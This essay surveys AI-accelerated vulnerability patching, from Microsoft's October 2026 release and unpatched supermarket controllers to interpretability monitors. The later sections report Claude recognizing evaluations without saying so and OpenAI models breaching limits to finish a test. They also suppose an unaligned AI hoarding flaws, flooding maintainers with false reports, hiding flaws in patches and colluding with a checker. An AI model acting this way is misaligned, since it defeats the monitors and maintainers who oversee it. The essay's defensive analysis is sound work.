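Microsoft shows how quickly a rich company can increase its output of patches. It fixed 163 flaws in April 2026 and 1,415 in October, according to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026). Other counts for October differ slightly, but all exceed 1,400. Microsoft credits AI for the volume. Its scanner uses more than a hundred specialized agents to look for suspicious code and test whether an attacker could exploit it, then passes the results to human engineers. The agents have considerable autonomy, but only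 briefly and within one step of a process that people run.

Microsoft's customers then had to install all these updates. Companies often test updates first to check that they do not disrupt other software, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the large releases are straining their security teams. The caution is reasonable, since Microsoft had to send out an emergency patch after the September release to repair what its updates had broken, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026). In a British survey, 22% of heads of security had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid the monthly update.

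When Microsoft released its October patches, attackers were exploiting only one of the flaws they fixed. CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with it. Dealing with one dangerous flaw that quickly takes people far less work than dealing with 1,400.

Some machines will never receive a patch. Clubic describes a controller for supermarket refrigerators that its manufacturer stopped patching in March 2026. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the controller, and the first attempted attack on one of VulnCheck's decoy machines came 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database. Investigators had also found these controllers among the equipment that saboteurs compromised in about 700 French supermarkets, an attack that France attributes to a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An AI could find the exposed controllers, but the only real remedies are for their owners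 to disconnect them from the internet and buy replacements.

### More autonomous defenders or better institutions

The gap between finding and fixing flaws gives some support to those who want more autonomous defenders. If attackers try a new flaw within two hours, a committee that meets once a week is too slow. Much of the checking is mechanical, since a program can test whether a supposed attack works. The systems in DARPA's contest did this without human help. AI could also write patches, test them against other software and prepare a short summary for the person who decides whether to use them.

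Automating approval and installation is riskier. If a system automatically installs a bad patch everywhere, it breaks every machine at once. A system with authority to change millions of computers would also be an attractive target for attackers. The Atlantic Council essay describes two attacks, in September 2025 and June 2026, in which malicious software copied itself through the services that distribute open-source packages. An automatic installer that trusted such a service could spread an attack faster than any person would.

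The same essay argues that attempts to secure open-source software by only finding and reporting flaws are likely to fail if they ignore the projects' ability to respond. Money may help, depending on what it buys. Anthropic has offered organizations that help maintainers $35 million in credits to use its models. These credits pay for more AI work, but curl's maintainer lacks the time to judge the results.

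Anthropic is also trying to speed up the slower steps. For serious flaws it reports from January 2027, it will give maintainers 30 days before publication instead of 90, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Anthropic argues that the old deadline was suited to a time when fixes came at human speed and others were unlikely to find the same flaw, and that neither is still true. The shorter deadline helps if maintainers can use AI to keep up, but otherwise attackers will get a description of an unpatched flaw two months sooner.

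On balance, the evidence favors automating more of the checking and patch writing, and better staffing the institutions that approve and install the patches. It gives little support to the idea that defenders need an AI with long-term goals. Such an AI would close the gap sooner only if people let it approve and install patches on its own, and a much simpler program with the same permission could also install them. The case for goal-directed planning is stronger for broader decisions, such as which software to secure first, who should get access to Mythos and how long maintainers should have. People made all of those decisions in 2026, and nobody tested whether an AI would have made them better.

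### A defense that only watches

AI developers also need to know whether their own models are becoming a threat. One way to find out is to read what happens inside a model, which requires no power to act. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes a method that translates the long lists of numbers Claude produces internally into a paragraph of English, then translates that paragraph back into numbers. The second translation checks the first, because a paragraph that left out too much would not lead back to the original numbers. A paragraph could still pass this check and contain a false detail.

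The method can detect things that a model does not write. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that Claude's internal activity indicated it had recognized an evaluation on 26% of a standard set of coding problems, but on less than 1% of real conversations. Claude mentioned this recognition far less often than its internal activity indicated it. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so detecting that recognition is useful to anyone checking whether a defense system has acquired a goal that nobody gave it.

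*Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that interpretability tools, which are used to study how models work internally, form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

A monitor of this kind needs no long-term plan, so it avoids much of the danger of a goal-directed defender. But something else has to act on its warnings, and false alarms can make that difficult. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude performs a million tasks a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise 90 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People would have to examine more than 100 alarms to find each real one. Stopping every flagged task automatically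 would be faster, but it would interrupt about 10,000 harmless tasks a day.

Anthropic can also monitor only the models it runs. Like a guardrail, the monitor does not directly protect against an AI that someone else controls or one that has copied itself to other computers.

### Human attackers

Most of the attackers in these cases are people, some of whom use AI. Google has confirmed that attackers used a previously unknown flaw and an AI-developed attack, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026). In November 2026, Google's researchers found an exposed server with a system for researching flaws and turning them into weapons. In both cases, people were apparently using AI for their own ends. The July 2026 breach comes closer to an attack by an AI acting against its developers' wishes, but the OpenAI models involved were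 trying to finish a test, not gain lasting control of anything.

These figures may not fully apply to a defense against unaligned AI. Attackers may leave more than 98% of flaws alone partly because skilled people are scarce and need only one way in. An AI that could run thousands of copies of itself might use many more flaws, leaving defenders who had patched only the most urgent ones badly exposed. Ranking flaws by known attacks also depends on attackers revealing which ones they use, and an AI could wait and save its best ones for a single occasion.

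Such an opponent could also interfere with the defense. Maintainers already receive more reports than they can read, so an unaligned AI could bury a real warning under thousands of plausible false ones. It could also offer a helpful patch with a new flaw hidden in it. More automation would help maintainers keep up, but only if the AI checking the patches was not working with the AI that wrote them.
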